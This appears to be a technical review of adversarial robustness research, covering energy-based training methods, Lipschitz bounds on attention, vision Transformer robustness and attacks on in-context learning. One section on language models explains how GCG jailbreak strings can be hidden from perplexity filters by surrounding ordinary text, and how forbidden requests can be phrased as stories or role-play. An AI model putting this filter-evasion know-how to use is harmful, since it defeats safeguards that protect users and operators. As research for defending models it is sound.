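If energy contributes to overfitting, changing it during training should help. In the 2024 study, Mirza and colleagues first tested which training images contribute most to robustness. They trained a robust network, sorted the images by the marginal energy it assigned them, and retrained from scratch with a different group left out each time. Leaving out the 6,500 correctly classified images with the highest energy hurt robustness about as much as leaving out all 3,317 misclassified ones. Leaving out the 6,500 images with the lowest energy had less effect.

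They conclude that misclassified images matter because of their high energy, not because the network gets them wrong. This is uncertain, because they had to remove almost twice as many correctly classified images as misclassified ones to get a similar effect. High-energy images may also simply be harder to classify, in which case energy would be a proxy for difficulty.

Their training method, Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), multiplies each image's loss by

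1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

An image with a marginal energy of −4 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with −12 gets 0.08, so the network learns less from images it already rates as very typical. With ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the more robust version of WEAT reached 49.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.46% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it reached 25.63%, compared with 24.29%.

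The 2025 study by Mirza and colleagues weakens the case for WEAT's loss weights. Most of these weights are below one, so they shrink the total loss and make weight decay relatively stronger. Weight decay affects robustness by itself. When the researchers rescaled the loss weights to remove this effect, WEAT scored 24.26% on CIFAR-100, no better than TRADES.

Their newer method, the Delta Energy Regularizer (DER), acts on the gap directly. It adds β times the following penalty to the training loss:

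max( √(ΔE(x)² + ΔE(x, y)²) − γ, 0 )

Here ΔE(x) is the energy gap, and ΔE(x, y) is the corresponding difference in joint energy for the correct class. The threshold γ, usually 0.2, leaves small differences unpenalised. If an attack changes the outputs from (6, 1, 0) to (5, 2, 0), the two differences are −0.95 and −1, and the penalty is 1.18. The researchers trained against PGD as usual and added the penalty in the final epochs, preferably once robust overfitting began.

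Each entry below gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, first for the best version during training and then for the final one.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.03 → 47.07 | 45.37 → 44.47 | 23.89 → 22.63 | 20.99 → 20.81 |
| With DER | 55.02 → 54.95 | 47.67 → 47.91 | 30.47 → 30.15 | 24.50 → 24.38 |
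| TRADES | 52.65 → 52.39 | 49.46 → 49.19 | 28.53 → 28.23 | 24.29 → 24.09 |
| WEAT, rescaled | 53.11 → 53.11 | 49.85 → 49.85 | 29.05 → 29.05 | 24.26 → 24.26 |

DER largely removed the late decline and improved on plain adversarial training under both attacks. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across eight networks, because the researchers changed the energies and measured the effect. But DER also penalises changes in the correct class's output, so the benefit may come from steadier outputs in general. A simpler penalty on the squared differences between all natural and adversarial outputs gave 48.35% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than DER.

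DER also looks better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it beat TRADES by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 1.8 under AutoAttack, so the PGD results alone would have given the wrong ranking.

In one-step training, DER prevented catastrophic overfitting. Over 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% robust accuracy, while adding DER gave 42.9% under AutoAttack. But an earlier remedy, adding stronger noise to the training images, gave 44.6% without an energy penalty. Combining the two also gave 44.6%.

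### Why some papers call adversarial inputs high-energy

Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as high-energy, which is compatible with Beadini and Masi's finding because the two concern different quantities. Zhu and colleagues mean the joint energy of the correct class, which they measured while training a network against PGD on CIFAR-10. At each stage of training, the attack raised this energy and the weight update lowered it again. The marginal energy showed no such pattern, as its change after an update fluctuated around zero. A successful attack can therefore make an image fit its correct label badly and still make it look typical overall.

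Jiang and colleagues also call adversarial inputs high-energy, but they go further and write that attacks move images into regions of low density. That would mean high marginal energy, but the distributions they plot are of joint energy.

| Study | Energy measured | Network | Adversarial compared with natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beadini and Masi | Marginal | Ordinary | Lower under PGD |
| Mirza and colleagues (2024) | Both | Ordinary | Under PGD, lower marginal and higher joint energy |
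| Zhu and colleagues | Joint, and marginal during updates | During adversarial training | Higher joint energy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Joint, in their plots | Adversarially trained networks and energy-based classifiers | Higher joint energy, but nearly the same after adversarial training |

Adversarial images can have low density under the true data distribution even if an ordinary classifier assigns them low marginal energy. Jiang and colleagues' plots therefore don't contradict the PGD results, but they also don't support a claim about the model's marginal density.

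Jiang and colleagues' training method searches for adversarial images with high joint energy, then reduces the energy gap between them and the originals. It reached 66.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without generated images prepared in advance. In a comparison with a weaker version, adding the energy term raised robust accuracy from 62.96% to 64.69%. The run without it collapsed at epoch 41, so the term may have helped mainly by keeping training stable.

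### Robust classifiers as image generators

Ordinary classifiers are poor at producing images, but adversarially trained ones can do it surprisingly well. To generate a ship, a program starts from a rough image and repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the joint energy of "ship", adding a little noise each time:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (η/2)·∇ₓE(xₜ, y) + √η·noise

Zhu and colleagues explain that the attack used in adversarial training finds points near real images where joint energy is high, and training then lowers the energy at those points. This leaves a broad, flat region of low energy around real images. In a network trained without adversarial examples, the lowest energies are elsewhere, so following the gradient toward lower energy leads away from realistic images.

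Training ordinary classifiers on noisy images provides a test of this explanation. Random noise also reaches points with higher energy, but less efficiently than an attack, so if the explanation is right, strong noise should produce more recognisable images than weak noise. The results matched this prediction. Generated objects were hard to recognise with a noise level of 8/255, while cars, birds and ships were recognisable at 24/255.

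Zhu and colleagues then made the energy part of training, which raised the Inception Score to 8.80, from 7.50 for earlier robust classifiers. The score is higher when images are varied and each clearly belongs to one class. In 2024, Mirza and colleagues reached 8.97 without training for image generation, by starting from the main patterns of variation in each class's training images.

Much of the generated images' resemblance to real ones comes from that starting point. In their 2025 study, Mirza and colleagues also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. For one robust network, the FID was 357 when they started from random noise and 65 when they started from random variations on a class's average image. They also found that the earlier method produced too little variety, such as mostly red cars. Starting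 from small groups of similar training images gave more variety but slightly worse scores.

More robust classifiers don't always generate better images. Among networks trained with an L∞ budget, an older one trained against PGD had an FID of 72 (lower is better), while the much more robust network of Wang and colleagues had 97. With an L2 budget, the order was reversed. Adversarial training seems to make a classifier's energies better match the distribution of real images, but robust accuracy doesn't measure how closely they match.

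### How far the energy score can be trusted

The labels used to train a classifier don't determine its marginal energy. Adding 100 to every logit for an image lowers the image's marginal energy by 100 without changing its class probabilities or loss. Ordinary training therefore never directly teaches a classifier which images are typical, and whatever the marginal energy measures is a by-product of learning to classify.

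Z, an integral over all possible images, is another obstacle because nobody can compute it for a large network. Researchers can compare two images on the same network, since Z cancels, but they can't convert an energy into a probability or tell whether an energy of −10 means the same thing on two networks.

Training a classifier to model the images as well as the labels gives the marginal energy a clearer meaning, but it doesn't make the classifier very robust. Jiang and colleagues tested an energy-based classifier of this kind, developed by Grathwohl and colleagues. It classified 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD attack, compared with 0.06% for an ordinary network and 55.1% for one trained against PGD.

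The networks named in these experiments are convolutional, mostly ResNets and WideResNets. The formulas also apply to a ViT, because it computes one output per class. An untargeted cross-entropy attack on an ordinary ViT can therefore increase the loss by raising the output for a wrong class. But the formulas don't determine how far the energies move or how much adversarial training closes the gap. Repeating the comparison of attacks on a ViT, before and after adversarial training, would measure both.

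### Perplexity of adversarial text

A language model has a more direct measure of how typical its input is. Multiplying its next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so there is no unknown Z. Researchers usually report perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

If each token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model.

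Machine-found attacks such as GCG often produce strings of unrelated word fragments and punctuation, with very high perplexity. Untargeted PGD has the opposite effect on an ordinary image classifier. The difference arises because GCG searches for a string that makes the model more likely to begin a forbidden answer, but its objective has no term for the probability of the prompt itself.

A filter can reject prompts with high perplexity, but ordinary text around an adversarial string can lower the perplexity of the whole prompt enough to hide the attack. Suppose a request has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by an adversarial string of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The string alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 158. Measuring perplexity over short stretches of text would expose the string, but it would also flag more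 legitimate input, such as computer code, serial numbers or text in a language the model knows poorly.

Low perplexity only means that a prompt's wording is ordinary, and a harmful request can be written in ordinary language. A person or another language model can phrase a forbidden request as a story, a role-play or a professional question, and the result may be as predictable as any other prompt. An automated search can also penalize unlikely text, much as Beadini and Masi added a marginal energy term to PGD, but this leaves fewer strings to choose from and can make the search harder.

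## How attention and in-context learning amplify small changes

A pixel change within the usual ImageNet budget shifts each entry of a ViT's patch embeddings slightly, by at most about 0.12 in the example given earlier. Self-attention can enlarge that shift because it multiplies parts of the input by other parts. One altered patch, or one altered example in a prompt, can change how the model uses the rest of its input.

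### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the most its output can move per unit of input change. Formally, it is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If K is 5, changing the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. For a linear layer measured in the L2 norm, K is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. When one layer feeds another, multiplying their constants gives an upper bound for the pair.

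A known constant gives a proof of robustness from a single run of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the rule for L2 changes: the predicted class can't change as long as

‖δ‖₂ ≤ (highest output − second-highest output) / (√2·K)

If the two outputs differ by 3, a network with K = 1 is guaranteed to keep its answer under any change of up to 2.12. With K = 100, the guarantee extends only to changes of up to 0.02. The guarantee applies whether or not the answer is correct, so a confidently wrong answer stays wrong throughout that range.

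An ordinary convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is usually far larger than the true value, so a large bound doesn't prove that a network is easy to fool.

### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all the weight matrices equal 1. The output at position i is then

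fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ·xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢxₖ)

If the first token is 0, all its products with other tokens are 0, so it gives each of the N tokens the same weight, 1/N. Differentiating the first output with respect to the first token gives

∂f₁/∂x₁ = variance of the tokens + 1/N

The variance can be as large as anyone likes, so no K is large enough for every input.

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is (0 + 100 + 100)/3 = 66.7. Adding 1/3 gives 67, so the first output moves 67 times as fast as the first token. Small changes to that token have these effects:

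| First token | Weights on the three tokens | First output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25, 0.66, 0.09 | 5.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.00 | 9.45 |

The slope of attention's output at zero grows with the square of the tokens' size, from 1 for the tokens 0, 1 and −1 to 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. The curve soon flattens away from zero because the output is a weighted average, which can never exceed the largest token.

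*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, moves its output by at most half as much as its input. On attention scores from the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3, the measured ratios were 0.4999 and 0.4995, very close to that limit. The amplification comes from the size of the tokens, which affects the calculation both before and after the softmax. In the example, the other two tokens have size 10, so moving the first token by 0.1 moves its scores against them by 1, in opposite directions. The changed weights then multiply the same large tokens again.

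### What normalisation changes

Real Transformers do limit the size of attention's inputs, because layer normalisation rescales each token's vector by its own mean and standard deviation. Before the learned scale and shift, a vector of 768 numbers always comes out with length √768, about 27.7. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use this to derive a finite bound for one attention head:

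K ≤ √3·‖V‖·√( ‖A‖²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n )

Here n is the number of tokens, R is the greatest length a token's vector can have, V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices. The bound grows with the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of tokens roughly doubles the bound.

Castin and colleagues also measured how sensitive attention layers are on ordinary text of 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT, sensitivity grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a text 16 times as long made attention about twice as sensitive. On inputs constructed to make sensitivity as high as possible, it grew as √n, so the same increase in length would make attention four times as sensitive. The researchers built these inputs directly as vectors, with one token set apart from a cluster of identical ones, and an attacker would still need to find words that produce such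 vectors. In pretrained GPT-2, sensitivity could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text, apparently because longer texts also produced larger vectors.

Normalisation can amplify a change. If the entries of a vector are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it enlarges any small difference. Brau and colleagues point out that this gain grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, which allows Kim and colleagues to derive a finite bound for layer normalisation. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the gain can still reach about 316.

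### The price of a Lipschitz Transformer

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance. They also had to make the query and key matrices identical to guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores become 0, −100 and −100. Nearly all of its attention weight then goes to itself, so its output changes by about as much as the token does.

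Distance-based attention performed about as well as standard attention in a small test on predicting text character by character. With a fixed learning rate, the best standard Transformer reached a loss of 1.017 and the best distance-based one reached 1.008 (lower is better). Standard models failed to train beyond 10 layers, whereas distance-based models trained with 18. Dividing each attention block by the upper bound on how much it could enlarge a change, so that it couldn't enlarge one, raised the loss to 1.246 with two layers, compared with 1.061 for the standard model. With 16 layers, the loss of these bounded models fell to 1.029.

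A small bound is much harder to meet when it applies to the whole network. A standard Transformer adds each block's output to its existing vectors. If a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. A 12-layer Transformer makes 24 such additions, so the bound can reach 2²⁴, or about 17 million, even if no block enlarges changes in its input.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, avoided this doubling by taking a weighted average of the old vector and the block's result. They also removed layer normalisation, changed how attention scales its scores, and limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training. Their language models had 145 million parameters and learned from internet text:

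| Upper bound on K | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful guarantee, though the true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. The researchers tested robustness on simpler networks without attention. Two of these networks had the same accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10, but the one with a bound of 15 kept more of that accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. This result supports limiting the constant in general, but the test didn't measure how much a Transformer would gain.

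The same difficulty appears in image models. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) found that Transformers rebuilt from Lipschitz components did not outperform comparable residual networks without attention. According to *LipShiFT* (2025), one reason is that the bound for distance-based attention depends on the size of the input and is hard to make tight.

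Some researchers have therefore given up attention. LipShiFT instead moves some of each token's features to neighbouring positions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines such shifts with matrices that preserve the length of every vector. Neither operation can enlarge the difference between two inputs, so the bound stays at 1. The LipNeXt networks reached one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images with a correct and provably stable label, by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no Transformer with guarantees over distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

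A less strict approach discourages sensitivity without guaranteeing the final label. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) estimates how strongly each number entering an attention layer can affect each number leaving it, and adds the total to the training loss. A BERT model trained this way to classify film reviews as positive or negative was 91.9% accurate on unaltered reviews, compared with 92.1% after ordinary training. Under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, it was 85.3% accurate, compared with 10.3% after ordinary training.

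The advantage over earlier defences was smaller, since one that adds random noise had kept 84.4% under TextFooler. For images, Bouri and colleagues used only FGSM and two-step PGD, which are too weak to distinguish real robustness from gradient masking, so the image results need confirmation with AutoAttack.

### Redirecting attention with one patch

An attacker can also exploit attention's product of queries and keys directly, by changing one patch so that the others attend to it. If a ViT's 196 patches and its class token all have equal scores for some position, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one patch's score by 3 increases its weight to 9%, and raising it by 6 increases it to 67%, even though the patch covers only 0.5% of the image.

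In 2022, Fu and colleagues built an attack called Patch-Fool around this effect. It picks a patch that already has a strong influence on the others, then changes its pixels to raise both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives from other positions. The basic version can change that patch without limit but must leave the rest of the image alone. This version fooled ViTs more often than convolutional networks, although the ranking depended on how many pixels in a patch the attack changed and by how much.

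The usual L∞ budget lets an attacker make small changes to every patch. Limiting the change to each pixel to 4/255 makes it harder to raise one patch's attention score by a large amount, but the attacker can still adjust queries and keys across the whole image. A defence that only looks for one conspicuous patch would miss such an attack.

### Which spatial frequencies carry an attack

Attention also affects which patterns in an image an attacker can use. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves represent fine texture and sharp edges.

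Park and Kim reported in 2022 that self-attention tends to smooth its input, whereas convolutions tend to emphasise high frequencies. The smoothing comes from averaging across patches. If neighbouring patches alternate between +1 and −1, an equal average cancels them, but a shift of +1 in every patch survives. Shao and colleagues had earlier found ViTs less sensitive than convolutional networks to high-frequency changes. Averaging between patches doesn't remove all fine detail, however, because the embedding step can still respond to texture inside a patch.

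Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies make attacks work. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and measured accuracy as they raised the cutoff. For comparison, they filtered natural images the same way.

Ordinary convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on attacked images as on natural ones when only low frequencies remained. As the researchers let in higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to 0%, because the added detail first helped the network recognise the object and later restored the attack. Three ViTs were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on natural ones at low frequencies, and the gap then widened quickly. The pattern also appeared on two other datasets and with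 three other attacks, including AutoAttack.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work mainly through middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies on ViTs. Blurring removes high frequencies, so it would remove less of an attack on a ViT. It would be a weak defence for convolutional networks too, since even the best filter cutoff left accuracy at around 40%. The attacks were also computed without the filter. An attacker who knew about it could include it in the gradient computation and concentrate the change in the frequencies it lets through.

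The frequencies an attack changes depend on the model's training as well as its architecture. On adversarially trained convolutional networks, attacked and natural images already differed at low and middle frequencies, and accuracy on attacked images levelled off at the network's robust accuracy instead of collapsing. Low-frequency attacks are therefore not unique to Transformers. Adversarial training may leave fewer weaknesses in fine texture, so successful attacks have to change broader patterns.

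### Forcing an answer with one example

A model learns in context when it infers a rule from examples in its prompt and applies it to a new case without changing its weights. Researchers often study in-context learning with linear regression because the correct rule is known. The prompt contains n examples, each pairing a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, the inner product of xᵢ and a hidden vector w. The model must predict the number for a query vector x_q.

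One way to solve the task is to start from w = 0 and take a single step of gradient descent on half the average squared error. With a step size of η, the new weights are (η/n)Σyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction is

ŷ = (η/n)·Σ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩

An attention layer without softmax can compute this. The inner product ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩ is the score between an example and the query, and yᵢ is the value that the score multiplies.

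Suppose the rule is y = 2a + b for x = (a, b), and the prompt gives four examples: (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → 1, (−1, 0) → −2 and (0, −1) → −1. With η = 2 and the query (1, 1), the prediction is (2/4)(2 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 3, which is correct. If an attacker wants the answer to be 100, they can replace the first label with 196:

(2/4)(196 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 100

In general, to force the answer T, the attacker adds n(T − ŷ)/(η⟨x₁, x_q⟩) to the first label. This works for any T unless the inner product is zero. With the query (0, 1), for instance, the first example has no effect on the prediction. The attacker can also keep the original label of 2 and change the vector to (49, 49), which again produces 100 for the query (1, 1).

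This weakness can occur even when the slope is shallow. Each unit added to the first label moves the prediction by only half a unit, but the label's total influence has no limit. A method that discarded outliers would probably ignore a label of 196, but it would be less likely to discard a label of 4, which is enough to move the answer from 3 to 4.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, prove that trained linear Transformers have this flaw. Their theorem covers a single attention layer without softmax, trained on an unlimited supply of regression tasks from a particular starting point. They show that some blocks of its weight matrices stay at zero throughout training, which leaves the prediction

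ŷ = (1/n)·Σ yᵢ·xᵢᵀW x_q

for some learned matrix W. If W is η times the identity matrix, this is the one-step predictor above.

At any point in training, an attacker can replace any one example and get exactly the answer they want. They can draw the new vector from the same normal distribution as the others and solve for its label, or choose any nonzero label and solve for the vector. The exception, a zero inner product, has probability zero when the vectors are drawn at random from a normal distribution. But the attacker must know the weights, the other examples and the query to calculate the replacement.

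### Attacks on GPT-2-style models

Anwar and colleagues also trained Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which includes softmax and several layers. Each prompt had 40 examples, each with a vector of 20 numbers. There is no exact formula for attacking these models, so the researchers used gradients to change selected examples until the prediction approached a chosen wrong answer.

Changing the vector of one example was enough to bring an eight-layer model's output close to the attacker's target. Attacks on labels usually had to change several labels, although one is enough for a linear Transformer. Adding layers didn't consistently improve robustness. Longer prompts improved it when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not when they could change a fixed share.

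Anwar and colleagues then tested whether attacks on one model worked on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers but steadily worse as models grew larger, even though the models performed similarly on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that large Transformers may learn different methods for the same task.

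They also compared the models with one-step gradient descent and ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. Earlier researchers had proposed both methods as descriptions of what Transformers do in this task. Attacks calculated for one-step gradient descent made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but didn't produce the intended answer, and attacks on the Transformers transferred poorly to ordinary least squares. These results are evidence that neither method exactly matches what the Transformers do, at least on unusual prompts.

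Failed transfer is only indirect evidence that two models use different algorithms. An attack designed to make one model output a precise number can miss on another that uses much the same method but responds slightly differently to extreme inputs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish different algorithms from different versions of one algorithm. Examining the models' internal computations would be a more direct test.

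### Adversarial training for in-context learners

Anwar and colleagues defended these models by training them on attacked prompts. During training, an attack of five gradient steps changed one or three examples in each prompt. Some models trained this way for all 500,000 steps, while others had 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 100,000 adversarial ones. The two schedules gave similar robustness. If an adversarial step takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary one, the second schedule needs little more than a third as much computation as the first.

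Models trained against changes to three examples became much more robust to changes in seven, especially when the training attack altered vectors. Training against altered vectors also helped against attacks on vectors and labels together, but only modestly against attacks on labels alone. It barely reduced ordinary accuracy, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately.

Robust regression is difficult even for algorithms designed for it, so this result is encouraging. But the task is simple, and the attacker could change only the examples, whose vectors and labels are continuous numbers. In text, an attacker has to find actual words that have the desired effect, and the model has to infer rules much less regular than a weighted sum.

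In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) analysed single-layer linear Transformers adversarially trained on many classification tasks. In their theory, such a model can classify robustly in a new task after seeing only unaltered examples, because it learns to rely on features that remain predictive under attack. The model needs many examples and loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs. They also assume that the examples are trustworthy, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who replaces one of them.

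## Vision Transformers before and after adversarial training

Self-attention can spread a change in one patch across the whole image, but this doesn't make ViTs easier to fool than convolutional networks. Researchers who compared the two in 2021 reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagreed about what counted as a fair comparison.

### The 2021 dispute

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. They tested publicly available ImageNet classifiers with ordinary training by running AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. The most robust ViT labelled 59.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with at most 16.7% for the convolutional networks.

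They attributed the difference to the ViTs' lower sensitivity to high-frequency changes, which suggests that ViTs rely less on fine texture. They measured this sensitivity by running PGD, keeping only the high or only the low frequencies of the resulting change, and adding those to the original image. Results from hybrid models fitted this explanation. A ViT that read features from a convolutional network instead of raw patches was more accurate on unaltered images but easier to fool. In T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches before the main layers, ten extra Transformer layers raised robust accuracy from 12.9% to 20.8%. But a larger pure ViT wasn't always more robust. ViT-S/16 did better than the larger ViT-B/16.

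In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such comparisons often set a ViT with about 86 million parameters against a ResNet-50 with 25 million. The models also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation (random changes made to training images). For a fairer test, they trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters, for 100 epochs each on ImageNet. The two were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 76.9% and 76.8% respectively.

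With a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the usual budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%. A budget of 0.001 is only a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the altered image with whole-number pixel values would erase the change. Any advantage the ViT has without adversarial training is therefore too small to help against a realistic attacker.

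Bai and colleagues then trained both models against one-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The results, in per cent, depended on a single component of the ResNet:

| Network | Activation function | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

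An activation function is the nonlinear step between layers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 where the input crosses zero, while the slope of GELU, the usual choice in Transformers, changes smoothly. Bai and colleagues attribute ReLU's weakness in adversarial training to this jump, which makes gradients less reliable. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack by nine points and eliminated the ViT's lead.

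This training wasn't identical for the two designs. DeiT-S used strong augmentation and AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation, so the ResNet kept its own recipe except that it used GELU. Shao and colleagues had avoided using the same settings for every model, arguing that one recipe may suit some models better than others. They compared models that their developers had tuned separately, so their results show how the available models differed but not why. Bai and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the architecture because changing one component closed the gap.

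The Transformer's apparent advantage against patch attacks also came from how the models were trained. Bai and colleagues used an attack that places up to four textured patches over at most 10% of an image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which resembles the attack because it pastes part of one image into another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix, and 52.4% with CutMix and random distortions.

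The ViT's advantage on unusual images not altered to fool it was harder to remove. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, and by 4.7 points on images with altered textures. Bai and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the self-attention design, since changing the training recipe had little effect. A network can therefore handle unfamiliar images better without being harder to attack.

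### Transfer between architectures

Black-box attackers often rely on transfer between models, but Shao and colleagues found that images built to fool ViTs transferred poorly to other networks. In the same year, Mahmood and colleagues found that a simple combination of ViTs and convolutional networks defended effectively against black-box attacks.

This protection depends on what the attacker knows and how strong the attack is. An attacker with the weights of both models can follow the gradient of their combined loss to look for one change to the input that fools both. Even without the weights, an attacker might do better than these transfer tests suggest. Shao and colleagues ran the tests with FGSM, a one-step attack, because earlier work had found that one-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones. Naseer and colleagues later asked whether attacks transferred poorly from ViTs because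 of the models or because the attack was weak.

### Size and data without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether larger models and datasets provide robustness by themselves. They tested 36 image classifiers, most of them Transformers, trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks, which used no gradients, covered images with geometric shapes, changed colours, added corruptions such as fog, or replaced photographs with drawings and other artistic versions. The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the change.

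With ten times as many training images, the average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower, and with ten times as many parameters it was 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on larger datasets, so these figures partly count the same effect twice. When the researchers fitted both factors together, they got

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46·log₁₀(training images) − 12.53·log₁₀(parameters)

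By this formula, doubling the parameters lowers the success rate by 3.8 points, while doubling the number of images lowers it by 0.14.

Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time, while the formula predicts about 20%. DINOv2-G is a ViT with 1.14 billion parameters, trained without labels on 142 million selected images. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many web images, came close to this result. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of images can matter more than their number, although DINOv2 also differs from the other models in how it was trained.

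Training on the altered images helped only against similar ones. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks, which helped the networks cope with new shapes and rotations but not new colours. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning ViTs on some common corruptions made them more accurate on new images with the same corruptions, but not on images with other kinds.

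These tests resemble an attack that uses ready-made altered images. They provide little evidence about attacks that follow the model's gradient, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the same trends would hold for those. DeiT-S's accuracy of 0% at 4/255 shows how large the difference can be.

### Recipes for training a robust ViT

Adversarial training can fail on a ViT with settings that work for ordinary training. When Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S against one-step PGD, it classified only about 4% of images correctly under a five-step attack. They traced the failure to strong data augmentation. Besides CutMix, the training used RandAug, which applies random distortions, and MixUp, which blends two images. Adding adversarial changes made the images too hard for the network to learn from.

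Their solution was to increase the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAug's distortion setting from 1 to 9. Accuracy under the five-step attack rose to about 44%. Training also became stable with the ResNet's recipe, which has no strong augmentation, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% on unaltered images and from 40.3% to 31.9% under 100-step PGD.

Bai and colleagues suggest two reasons for this loss. ViTs overfit easily without strong augmentation, and the ResNet's optimiser, SGD, applies the same learning rate to every weight even though the gradients in attention layers vary greatly in size. AdamW compensates for these differences.

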